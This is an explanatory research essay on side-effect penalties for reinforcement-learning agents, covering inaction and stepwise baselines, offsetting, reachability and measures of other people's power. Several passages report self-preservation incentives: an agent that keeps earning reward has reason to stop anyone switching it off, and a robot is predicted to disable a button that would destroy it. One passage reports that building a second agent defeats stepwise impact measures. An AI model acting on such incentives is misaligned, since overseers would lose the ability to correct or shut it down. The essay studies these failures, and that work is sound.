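The starting-state baseline gives an agent a reason to take the sushi, because the penalty includes changes that other people make. The other two baselines avoid this by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. In the inaction baseline, the agent does nothing from the start. In the stepwise inaction baseline, it acts as it really did until the last step, and does nothing only then. Krakovna and colleagues recommended the stepwise baseline in 2019 and the inaction baseline in 2020. Either one can lead an agent to let a vase break, though in different circumstances.

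### Putting the vase back on the belt

Krakovna and colleagues tested the inaction baseline on the earlier example of a vase on a conveyor belt. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. Episodes last 20 steps and moving doesn't reduce the reward, so after the rescue the agent still has time to act but no more reward to gain. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent can get closer to that state by putting the vase back and letting it break. Undoing an effect of one's own earlier action to return to the baseline is called *offsetting*.

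Suppose we count just two states, vase whole and vase broken, and the vase has already broken in the baseline. The agent needs four steps to put the rescued vase back on the belt and let it fall. At γ_r = 0.99, the broken state has a reachability of 1 from the baseline and 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, from the agent's state. Averaged over the two states, the loss is about 0.02 per step. With ten steps left, the total penalty is 0.20β if the agent leaves the vase in safety, but only 0.03β if it puts the vase back, because the loss shrinks as the vase nears the end of the belt and then disappears. The saving is small, but the agent already has its reward of 50 and gives up none of it by breaking the vase.

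This penalty exists only because the formula treats a broken vase as something people might ask for. Giving the broken state a smaller weight would shrink the penalty, but only a weight of zero would remove the incentive, because avoiding even a small penalty is enough to change the agent's choice.

The 2019 results with the inaction baseline depended on discounting and on the summary function, which determines whether the penalty covers only losses or both losses and gains.

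| Penalty | What it covers | Without discounting | With γ_r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability of the baseline state | – | leaves the vase safe | puts it back |
| Relative reachability | losses only | leaves the vase safe | puts it back |
| Relative reachability | losses and gains | puts it back | puts it back |
| Attainable utility | losses only | not tested | sometimes puts it back |
| Attainable utility | losses and gains | not tested | puts it back |

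Krakovna and colleagues attribute the mixed result for attainable utility to convergence problems. Agents with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1 on the hidden measure of safety, while penalized agents that put the vase back scored 0. These were the results for the best of eight values of β, so tuning didn't help. Every penalty worked with the starting-state baseline, in which the vase is whole, and with the stepwise baseline.

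A penalty that also counts gains in reachability causes offsetting even without discounting. After the rescue, the agent can reach the state with a whole vase, which the baseline can't. In the two-state example, this gain adds 0.5 to the deviation at every step until the vase breaks.

Undiscounted relative reachability that penalizes only losses doesn't penalize the rescue, so the agent has nothing to offset. More generally, in a deterministic environment, any state the agent can reach after a step was already reachable before it, through that step. The set of reachable states therefore never grows, so the agent can't regain lost reachability by undoing something.

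The agent can still prevent a loss that hasn't happened yet, which is sometimes the wrong thing to do. Suppose the agent earns its reward for putting an old vase on a belt that leads to a crusher. If it had done nothing, the vase would have stayed whole, so once it has its reward, it can avoid the penalty by taking the vase off before it reaches the crusher. Removing the discount also leaves reversible changes unpenalized, so Krakovna and colleagues concluded that a designer who wants to penalize those changes too needs the stepwise baseline.

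The summary function also affected whether agents left their off switch alone, so a designer can't choose it with offsetting alone in mind.

### Comparing one action at a time

With the stepwise baseline, the agent gets any penalty for moving the vase as soon as it does so. At the next step, the baseline already has the vase standing safely on the floor. Putting the vase back would depart from that baseline and bring its own penalty, so the agent has no reason to do it.

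This baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, so the penalty is small or zero. By the time the vase falls, it would fall whether or not the agent did anything at that step, so the baseline includes the breakage.

The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a simulation of what would follow if the agent did nothing from now on. The method runs one rollout from the agent's current state and another from the baseline state, and compares them. In the original version, which came from the work on attainable utility, researchers compared the two at a single later time, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over all later times. For each state $x$, they define

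$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, R\big(s^{(k)}; x\big)$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the state after $k$ steps of doing nothing from $s$. The weights add up to 1, and earlier times get more of the weight. The penalty then uses $RV_x$ in place of ordinary reachability:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\max\big(RV_x(s'_t) - RV_x(s_t),\, 0\big)$$

Suppose again that the vase is either whole or broken, that γ_r is 1 and γ is 0.99, and that the vase will break two steps after the agent puts it on the belt. In the baseline rollout, the whole vase stays reachable. In the rollout with the vase on the belt, it is reachable only at the first two time steps, which have a combined weight of 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. The agent therefore gets a penalty of 0.98/2 = 0.49 for putting the vase on the belt, nearly the 0.5 it would get for smashing it at once. If the vase took a hundred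 steps to fall, the penalty would be only 0.18.

In these rollouts, the agent never acts again. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent considering a jump could not account for its planned landing, because in the simulation it does nothing after leaving the ground. They suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead.

### The open door

The same assumption causes a more serious problem, which Krakovna and colleagues described in 2020. In their example, an agent has to open the door to leave the house and go to the store. The wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it.

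With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout simulates it doing nothing afterward while the wind comes in and breaks the vase. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase. Closing the door doesn't cancel the earlier penalty, and walking away adds no further penalty.

The table shows the deviation at each step, using the same simplified vase and the same discounts.

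| | Stepwise, leaves door open | Stepwise, closes door | Inaction, leaves door open | Inaction, closes door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the door | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| Next step | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Each later step | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The stepwise agent gets the same penalty whether or not it closes the door, so it will leave the door open if closing it takes any extra time. Discounting reachability makes this worse. Once the door is closed, a broken vase is two steps away, since the agent would have to open the door again and wait for the wind. The stepwise formula treats this as a loss compared with the default, in which the vase breaks. With γ_r = 0.9, it adds a penalty of (1 − 0.81)/2, or about 0.1, for closing the door.

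In the inaction baseline, the agent stays at home and the vase stays whole. Opening the door brings no penalty by itself, because the agent can still close it. If the agent leaves the door open, it is penalized as soon as the vase breaks, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

Krakovna, posting as Vika, gave a version with higher stakes. A car accelerates towards its destination and then keeps a constant speed unless the agent acts. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. When the stepwise agent accelerates, it gets the penalty for hitting the pedestrian, whether or not it later stops. From then on, the collision will happen if the agent does nothing, so braking would probably also be penalized.

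Closing the door and stopping at the light are both offsetting, since each counteracts something the agent did earlier. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to do either, along with the incentive to put the vase back on the belt.

### Why the recommendation changed

In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues treated offsetting simply as bad behavior. Across their gridworlds, the best results came from relative reachability or attainable utility with the stepwise baseline, and from undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline. They preferred the stepwise baseline, though they called it problematic in some settings. Krakovna later said on the AXRP podcast that the offsetting test pointed at something important but that her view of it had changed.

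The 2020 paper distinguishes effects that are part of the task from effects of getting it done. The agent earns its reward for saving the vase on the belt, so it shouldn't undo the rescue. It opens the door only to get to the store, so it should undo the effects of opening it where it can. No baseline can separate these cases, because the difference depends on the purpose of the task. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend the inaction baseline, which lets the agent offset both kinds of effect, and rely on the task reward to keep it from undoing what the task was meant to achieve. They argue that a designer can't list everything the agent should leave alone but can reasonably be expected to describe what the task should achieve.

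In practice, this means rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, instead of only at the moment of completion. Suppose the agent on the conveyor belt earns 1 at every step while the vase is whole. In the earlier example, with ten steps left, putting the vase back would reduce the penalty by 0.17β but lose seven steps of reward. The agent would put it back only if β were above about 42. If the penalty also covered gains, the threshold would be about 2, so whether this remedy works still depends on β.

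Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward high enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be high enough to make it ignore other damage that comes with the completed task. Second, many tasks have no single point of completion and give rewards along the way. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. In the example, an agent switched off with ten steps left would lose up to 10 in reward. They conclude that offsetting is still unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline.

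None of the 2020 gridworlds contains a delayed effect like the open door or a task that the agent could gain from undoing. The new recommendation is therefore supported only by worked examples, whereas the 2019 paper showed trained agents putting the vase back.

Another reason to avoid using the stepwise baseline with the future-task reward is that it brings back interference, as Rohin Shah pointed out. The value of the future task includes the baseline's own expected reachability. With the stepwise baseline, the agent can raise this term because each baseline starts from a state the agent helped bring about.

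Without discounting, the term in the sushi room falls to 24/576, or about 0.04, if the agent lets the person eat. If the agent moves the dish to a spot where it can push the dish again, the dish is still there after one step of doing nothing, and the term stays much higher. So the agent again gains by taking the dish. Relative reachability doesn't include this term, so a designer can combine it with the stepwise baseline without creating this incentive.

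The inaction baseline also has the practical drawback of depending on how many steps have passed since the start, while the stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state. Standard learning methods assume that the current state contains everything relevant to the reward, which isn't true with an inaction baseline unless the state includes a clock. In her post, Krakovna suggests picking a single baseline state at random from the inaction rollout, or computing one penalty at the start by comparing a rollout of the agent's policy with a rollout of doing nothing. The second option requires a complete model of the environment, while an inaction rollout only requires predicting what happens when the agent does nothing.

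### Between one step and the whole episode

Researchers have looked for baselines that allow the agent to close the door but not to break the vase it has rescued. Krakovna's post proposes restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. Once the agent has earned its reward of 50 for rescuing the vase from the belt, the new baseline has the vase safely on the floor, so there is no effect to offset. On the way to the store, the agent earns nothing until it arrives, so the baseline is still the house with the door shut. To catch delayed damage, the method has to compare rollouts at every restart and at the end. It also assumes that rewards are rare and come only from completing the task. If the agent earned a small reward at every step, the baseline would restart each time and behave much like the stepwise baseline.

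In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest limiting the baseline to a fixed period. The agent chooses a policy for the next τ steps and compares the result with doing nothing for those τ steps. This is the stepwise baseline when τ is 1 and the inaction baseline when τ covers the whole episode. A moderate τ lets the agent open a door and close it again without encouraging it to reverse something it did long ago. Naiff and Goel think reversing old changes is the more dangerous kind of offsetting, because people may have made decisions that depend on those changes. The agent would still miss any damage that appears after the period ends, and it could still undo its task within the period.

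Another approach is to refund the penalty when the agent repairs the damage. *All's Well That Ends Well* (Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, 2022) uses a distance between states and proves that the total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. As Naiff and Goel present the method, the penalty at each step is $\gamma d_{t+1} - d_t$, where $d_t$ is the distance from the baseline at time $t$. Added up with discounting, all the intermediate distances cancel:

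$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\, d_{t+1} - d_t\big) = \gamma^T d_T - d_0$$

The agent starts at the baseline, so $d_0$ is zero and only the final distance $d_T$ counts. If the agent opens a door, closing it again cancels the whole penalty. But if the baseline is inaction from the start, putting the rescued vase back on the belt also cancels the penalty for rescuing it.

Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would be allowed to undo anything except the effects of reaching the goal, such as the rescued vase staying whole. This requires someone to know the graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a distinct goal.

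None of these proposals has replaced the stepwise baseline in practice. Tong and colleagues chose it in 2025 for the water-vat experiments because it doesn't penalize the same action repeatedly or penalize doing nothing. Both reasons date from 2019, and neither addresses the open-door problem.

The post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes another way around the stepwise baseline. If the agent builds a second agent, the second keeps acting even when the first does nothing, so its actions become part of the baseline, like the wind coming through the open door. The post argues that this defeats every impact measure used with the stepwise baseline. With the inaction baseline, building a second agent makes no difference to measures that depend only on the state of the world. Relative reachability isn't one of these, since it depends on what the agent itself can reach.

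### What counts as doing nothing

Both inaction baselines need a definition of doing nothing. Krakovna said on AXRP that doing nothing has no clear definition in the real world, unlike in a gridworld, and that this is one of the obstacles to using these penalties in the real world.

The 2019 paper gives the example of a car on a winding road. If the agent stops steering, the car soon crashes, so with the stepwise baseline both rollouts end in a crash. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The same is true of almost any other damage. Relative reachability cannot exceed the average reachability from the baseline, so if a crash leaves only 1% of states within reach, the penalty for any action cannot be much more than 0.01β.

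The inaction baseline avoids this if the trip starts with the car parked. But Lindner and colleagues point out that if an agent takes over from a human driver on a highway, doing nothing from the start also leads to a crash. They want the baseline to be a policy known to be safe, and they consider this an open problem for any task that needs continuous control. Following the road would be a better default for the car, but such a default is hard to define without referring to the task.

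Krakovna and colleagues use the baseline only to represent what happens by default, so they don't require it to be safe. This works for the person eating sushi but less well for the car, since a driver who lets go of the wheel does cause the crash. An earlier definition by Armstrong and Levinstein, which both papers discuss, avoids this problem by taking inaction to mean that nobody ever switched the agent on, in which case somebody else might have been driving. But this definition is hard to turn into a policy that a program can simulate, and Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of baseline policy to later work.

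Some later suggestions replace inaction with ordinary behavior. In the comments on Krakovna's post, Alexander Turner proposed training a less capable policy to represent what should normally happen, and using it in place of doing nothing at each step. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related idea from Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision to a human. Kosoy's reference is the expected performance of an agent that always does so. It is a standard for performance, but a designer could adapt it to measure side effects. For the car, the baseline would then be to return control to the driver, if there is one ready to take it.

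## Does keeping states reachable for the agent protect other people?

Keeping states reachable for the agent protects other people only where they can do what the agent can. Relative reachability and the future-task reward both measure the agent's ability to reach each state, and a robot may be taller than the people around it or know a password that they don't. Changing the baseline does not fix this, because both sides of the comparison still depend on the agent's abilities.

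### A key on a high shelf

A robot takes the key to a supply cupboard from its hook, gets what it needs, locks the cupboard again and leaves the key on a shelf that nobody else can reach. If we count only where the key is and whether the cupboard is locked, there are four states. The table shows which of them the robot and a colleague can bring about before and after the robot uses the key, assuming that the robot then leaves.

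| State | Robot, before | Robot, after | Colleague, before | Colleague, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key on hook, cupboard locked | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Key on hook, cupboard unlocked | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Key on shelf, cupboard locked | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Key on shelf, cupboard unlocked | yes | yes | no | no |

The robot has not lost access to any state, so its relative reachability penalty without discounting is 0. The colleague can no longer get into the cupboard, so the same formula applied to the colleague gives 2/4. Weighting the states unequally would not change the robot's penalty, because its loss is zero for every state.

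The formulas can also penalize changes that hardly affect other people. In the box gridworld, a box in the corner is stuck only because the agent can push but not pull. A person who could pull it out would lose little.

The formulas leave other people out because, in Krakovna and colleagues' derivation from future tasks, the agent that did the current task also does the next one. If the robot is always there to fetch the key when someone asks, putting it on the high shelf does little harm. It becomes a problem if the robot breaks down, leaves or works for somebody else.

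### Putting other people's prospects into the reward

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, replace the agent's own future tasks with a probability distribution over value functions. A value function $V$ gives the total reward that someone can expect from each state onwards. The functions in the distribution may belong to different people, or they may describe different things that one person might want. When the agent finishes its task in state $s'$, its reward for that step is

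$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

where $r_1$ is the agent's own task reward and $P(V)$ is the probability of each value function. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much the agent's own reward and everyone else's prospects count. Before the last step, the agent receives only $\alpha_1 r_1$.

The future-task reward without discounting is a special case of the general version. With γ = 1, its weight of 1 − γ on the earlier steps is zero, so the added reward comes only at the end. Suppose every value function in the general version belongs to the acting agent, with one function for each goal state and a reward of 1 for reaching it. The two rewards are then identical if $P$ gives each function the probability $F(i)$, $\alpha_1$ is 1 and $\alpha_2$ is β. The general version does not assume that everyone acts optimally, so $V$ can describe what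 a person would actually achieve.

In one of the paper's experiments, two agents each have to make a box in a factory, but they share the only key that lets them in. The acting agent learns its policy, while the other follows a fixed one. The table shows the reward each agent earns when $\alpha_1$ is 1.

| Caring coefficient $\alpha_2$ | What the acting agent does | Acting agent | Other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
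| below 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| above 1 | lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the acting agent's reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 90, so it is worthwhile once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Going second lowers the acting agent's reward by another 8 and raises the other agent's by 8, so it is worthwhile only when $\alpha_2$ is above 1.

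### Five people and a mail room

In another experiment, the acting agent does not need to know how much reward anyone else would get. Each of five other agents, A to E, has one *option*, a skill it can start only from certain states. Here the skill is collecting a package from a locked mail room, and an agent can start it only if it can reach the key. When the acting agent finishes, it receives $\alpha_2$ times the probability that whichever agent next wants to use its option can start it. Each of the five agents has a 1/5 probability of being next.

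The acting agent picks up the key, collects its own package and has to leave the key in one of three places. It can enter every room. Of the others, only C and D can enter Room 1, everyone except E can enter Room 2, and all five can use the common area. The acting agent gets a reward of −1 for each step, and Room 1 is the closest place to leave the key.

| $\alpha_2$ | Added reward for Room 1 (40% can use the key) | Room 2 (80%) | Common area (100%) | Where the agent leaves the key |
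|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | Room 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | Room 2 |
| 25 | 10 | 20 | 25 | Common area |

With a coefficient of 1, choosing Room 2 instead of Room 1 adds 0.4, which isn't worth one extra step. With a coefficient of 5, it adds 2, enough to offset two extra steps. Going on to the common area would add only 1 more. With a coefficient of 25, the common area is worth 5 more than Room 2. The agent's choices therefore imply that Room 2 is at most two steps out of its way and that the common area is at most five steps further.

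An agent with the undiscounted future-task reward would use Room 1 at any β. It can fetch the key from any of the three places, so they differ only in how far it has to walk.

Averaging over people can still leave someone out. At a coefficient of 5, the agent leaves the key where E can't get it, because including E is worth only 1. Alamdari and colleagues also define a reward based on the value function with the lowest value. In the mail room example, the agent would then get nothing for leaving the key in either room, since each excludes somebody, and the full coefficient for leaving it in the common area.

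The equal weights here apply to options, not to states. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, note that equal weights make the added reward proportional to the number of options that can still be started. In the mail room, this treats the five agents equally because each has one option. If A had three uses for the key, A would count three times as much as E.

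The approach requires more information from the designer than reachability does. Alamdari and colleagues did not try to work out how to get a realistic distribution over value functions, and they point out that different people's rewards may not be on the same scale. Their method also assumes that the others act after the agent has finished, except in a separate version for agents acting at the same time. If the others expect negative rewards, the agent may gain by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there is no discounting, the agent's own reward is negative at every step, and the agent has some way to finish.

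### When helping one person harms another

An agent that protects one person's abilities may fail to protect another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that helps one user while a bystander moves around the same small grid. Boxes can block either person. Each person earns a reward for reaching a goal square, and then a new goal appears elsewhere.

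Yang and colleagues measure the bystander's influence with a form of empowerment, calculated for the way the bystander actually acts rather than the most informative way of acting. The assistant *disempowers* the bystander if the bystander's total influence over the episode is lower than with a reference assistant that moves at random.

They generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four levels of capability. In every layout, they trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

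| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The result ranged from 27% to 96% depending on what the assistant was trying to do. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way. The other assistant assumed that the bystander moved at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had already allowed for those movements.

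The percentages measure how often bystanders lost influence, not how much they lost. They also depend on the baseline. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner and the assistant never moved the box, because the user's goal never appeared there. This counts as disempowerment because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes have freed the bystander. It would not count if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing. In another layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode, which is harm against either baseline.

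The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on a separate set of 110 layouts, in which people had to collect a key before they could enter their goal. An assistant that considered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also received more reward, but the user received significantly less. The joint objective also requires the assistant to know which actions each bystander can take, which is less realistic with more bystanders.

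### Would reachability for the bystander be enough?

Yang and colleagues argue that reachability measures would miss some of this harm. If a state stays accessible only because other agents or outside forces bring it about, the bystander's own actions make less difference, but measured access stays the same.

This is a fair criticism of relative reachability as Krakovna and colleagues defined it, though a simpler objection is that it measures the assistant's access and not the bystander's. Much of the problem goes away if we calculate it for the bystander. A state's reachability is then the bystander's chance of getting there by their own best policy, given what the assistant will do. Boxes across the bystander's path lower the reachability of their goal, and so does an assistant that stays on it. When Yang and colleagues define a typical case of disempowerment, in which the assistant closes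 a bottleneck, they require the set of states the bystander can reach to shrink.

Freezing the bystander once for three steps only delays them, so undiscounted reachability doesn't change. With γ_r = 0.9, the delay multiplies the reachability of every other square by 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the assistant freezes the bystander again whenever they try to move, the reachability of every other square falls to 0 even without discounting.

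The argument also fails when the outcome is random. If a bystander could choose between two floors in a lift, and the assistant instead picks the floor by tossing a coin, the reachability of each floor falls from 1 to 1/2.

The argument does hold when others bring about every state regardless of what the bystander does. For example, suppose a bystander could walk freely between four rooms until the assistant permanently locked them in a cart that goes through each room in turn. Undiscounted reachability is still 1 for all four rooms, because the bystander will pass through each one, but their empowerment is zero because nothing they do affects where they are.

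A designer could cover this case and still use reachability by subtracting the probability that the bystander would reach each state by doing nothing. Before the cart, doing nothing would have kept the bystander in one room, so reaching the other three depended on their actions. In the cart, their actions don't affect whether they reach any room, so the average loss is 3/4. However, both this version and empowerment would also count some welcome help as a loss. For example, a person whose breakfast arrives every morning whatever they do has less influence over breakfast than someone who has to make it.

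The experiments do not settle which measure is better. To estimate the bystander's influence in a given state, Yang and colleagues simulate three steps in which the assistant and the user move at random. The estimate therefore depends on where everyone and everything is, not on what the trained assistant would do next. The assistant can lower it only by creating a worse arrangement, such as a blocked path, which would usually reduce reachability for the bystander too. The estimate would miss a case like the cart, where the assistant's later behavior matters.

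### Helping without knowing the goal

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) instead reward an agent for increasing what another agent can reach. They define an agent's *choice* as the number of states it can reach within $n$ steps. The helper has no task of its own and maximizes the choice of the other agent, called the leader, without knowing what the leader wants. Each reachable state counts once, so this measure also treats all of them alike.

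In one gridworld, the leader could get an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that opened a door. The helper learned to do this when the horizon $n$ was long enough and the discount factor was high enough. In another gridworld, the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor and the leader needed no help. A helper with a short horizon and a high discount factor blocked the entrance. There are fewer places to go from inside a dead end, so keeping the leader out counted as giving it more choice. A longer horizon prevented this mistake.

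Counting states was too slow in larger environments, so Franzmeyer and colleagues used the unpredictability of the leader's next action instead. In a game where two agents must gather apples together, a helper using this measure did about as well for the leader as one that shared the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three such helpers protected the leader better than helpers that shared its reward, perhaps because the measure gave them feedback at every step rather than only when the leader was caught. But unpredictability is a weaker measure of how much choice the leader has, because a leader that knows exactly where it is going is predictable and so scores low even if nothing is stopping it.

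Helping without guessing a person's goal is most useful when guessing is risky. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) simulated a person surrounded by four blocks that only the assistant could move. When the assistant maximized the person's empowerment, the person reached their goal in every trial, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates also succeeded every time, in 2.6 steps. But it succeeded in only 55% of trials when the real goal wasn't one of the candidates, and in 50% when every square was a candidate. It failed when it put a block on the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues.

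*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) proves that greater influence guarantees a person at least a certain average reward if the horizon is long enough. The proof assumes that the person's possible rewards are uniformly distributed over states and that every state is reachable from the start. The paper also gives an example to show that people do not always want more options. Having a child limits where a family can go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages them from having children for that reason.

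Measuring someone else's options does not remove the incentive to interfere. For example, a helper that maximizes a diner's options without comparing them to a baseline has a reason to delay the diner's sushi meal, since the diner can reach fewer states after eating it.

### Power shared among several people

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, use many possible goals but score them by what people would actually achieve. Their revised version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, says that relative reachability and attainable utility take the agent's perspective instead of measuring what humans can do. For person $h$ and goal $g$, let $C_h^g$ be the discounted probability that the person attains the goal, given a model of how they would act if they wanted it. With the recommended setting, the person's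 power in bits is

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} \big(C_h^{g}\big)^2$$

Every goal has the same weight, but squaring the probability that a person can attain each one favors goals they can attain reliably. If we ignore discounting, two goals that a person is certain to attain add up to 2, while four goals with even chances add up to 1. The model also accounts for human mistakes. In one worked example, where a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the robot asks for one confirmation before doing something that ends the episode.

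The formula for several people is meant to stop the robot from helping one person at another's expense:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

Here ξ sets how strongly the robot avoids inequality. Suppose two people can each choose between two goals that they are certain to reach, so each has 1 bit of power. With ξ = 1, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and $P$ is 0. If the robot leaves one person with a single goal and gives the other a thousand, the sum is 1 + 0.001 and $P$ falls slightly below 0, so the robot would not make this change. Yang and colleagues' joint objective, which adds up their power, would favor the change because the total rises from 2 bits to almost 10.

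The protection depends on how many other people would gain. With three people at 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. Taking away one person's last choice while giving the other two almost unlimited power lowers the sum to about 1, and a lower sum counts as an improvement. The paper proves that one person's last binary choice is safe only when at most $2^ξ - 1$ other people would benefit from its removal. Protecting that choice against gains to seven others would require ξ to be at least 3.

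Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a gridworld with one person behind a locked door. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. Because there was only one person, the test could not show how the formula shares power between people. The 2026 paper adds theory but no experiments.

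These measures also count the robot's own help as part of a person's power. If a person can rely on the robot to fetch the key from the high shelf, they lose little when it leaves the key there. This also gives the robot a reason to protect itself. The 2026 paper predicts that it would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that would destroy it, because destroying it would end its help for good. To make people less dependent on the robot, the paper suggests having it assume a small chance, at every step, that it will start acting at random or even against people's power, which would give it a reason to put the key back on its hook.

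## When is a uniform distribution over goal states a reasonable choice?

The designer has to decide how much each goal counts, whether a penalty measures the agent's abilities or somebody else's. Krakovna and colleagues chose a uniform distribution in 2020 to spare the designer that decision. The agent computes the added reward as it learns about its environment, so nobody has to list what it might damage, and the reward can cover damage that nobody foresaw. They argue that hand-written penalties nearly always leave gaps, and that more capable systems will be better at finding those gaps.

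A uniform distribution requires less from the designer than some other methods because it needs only the states. Two of those methods need somebody to describe the environment as a set of features, such as whether the vase is whole. In one, the agent may change certain features and has to ask a supervisor about the rest. In the other, the agent assumes that people have already arranged the starting state to suit themselves, and infers from it what they want to keep.

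### Saving the eggs

When β is large, an agent will save its eggs for a possible future cake and never make breakfast, as a NeurIPS reviewer feared. Suppose a kitchen has six eggs, each either whole or used, and the agent earns a reward of 5 for making breakfast with two of them. If we ignore discounting, using two eggs makes three quarters of the states unreachable. If the penalty is applied once, at the end, the agent makes breakfast only when β is below about 6.7.

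Tuning β on breakfast ensures that the agent makes breakfast, but the same β may be too high for another task. At β = 6, baking a cake that takes four eggs would also earn 5 but incur a penalty of 5.6, so the agent would not bake it.

Tuning β also can't make the agent more careful when eggs are scarce. The penalty for using two eggs is 0.75β whether the kitchen starts with two, six or sixty, because each egg used halves the number of reachable states. Changing only the description of the kitchen can make the agent more careful, even if all states still have equal weight. If the state records only how many eggs are left, a kitchen with six eggs has seven possible states, and using two eggs rules out two of them, for a penalty of 2β/7. The penalty is 2β/61 with sixty eggs and 2β/3 with only two, so the agent uses eggs freely when there are plenty and hesitates over the last ones, as a person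 might.

This is an old problem for the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. Suppose we know nothing about the color of a book. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the probability of red is 1/2, but if they are "red", "blue", "green" and "any other color", it is 1/4. The rule doesn't determine which list to use. Similarly, if the state records only whether a vase is whole or broken, breaking it puts half the states out of reach. If the state instead records nine degrees of damage, each of which can get worse but never better, a light knock rules out just one state in ten. The more detailed description cuts the penalty by four fifths, even though all states still count equally.

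On AXRP, Krakovna advised making the description of states as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences people care about. She hoped that a household robot would learn suitable features from the tasks people gave it. She also thought that no measure of impact could be both useful and neutral about human values. She discussed Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Usually nobody would mind, but they might if it was some special kind of water, and the agent can't know this without some information about what people want. A designer who uses a uniform distribution therefore doesn't have to choose weights, but still has to decide which differences make two states distinct.

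### A museum and a sample of ten goals

Half of all goal states require any given statue to be whole. This addresses the reviewer's worry about a robot in a museum only if the agent considers every goal, or at least a representative sample. Krakovna and colleagues' agents used samples of ten goals.

Ten uniformly drawn goals are enough to protect the first statue. Breaking it rules out five of them on average, and between two and eight in 98% of samples. The samples become less informative once the agent has lost other options. If its task has already required four irreversible changes that each halved the number of reachable states, only one goal in sixteen is still reachable. A sample of ten then contains no reachable goal 52% of the time, and in those samples breaking a statue doesn't change the reward. These errors average out over many samples, so they make learning slower and noisier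 but don't bias it.

Bias can come from where the agent gets its goals. The neural agents drew their goals from 100 stored states they had visited. Suppose a robot breaks a certain statue early in most of its practice runs, so that the statue is whole in only five of the stored states. Breaking it then rules out 5% of the goals instead of half, and 58% of samples contain no goal that requires it to be whole. A robot that had never broken anything would have the opposite bias, because all its stored goals would require every statue to be whole. Breaking any statue would then rule out all of those goals.

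### Learning the weights from people

In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues proposed replacing the equal weight $1/|S|$ with a separate weight $w_s$ for each state, learned from human feedback. In the method they cite, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior, and a program fits a reward function to their choices. In their 2020 paper, they suggested learning the distribution of future tasks in the same way. They did not test the idea in either paper.

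Human feedback is also limited, because people can only judge situations they have seen. Krakovna and colleagues thought it unclear how well an agent could learn to avoid side effects from human oversight, since this would depend on how varied those situations were. They suggested starting with the automatic reward and using feedback to adjust it.

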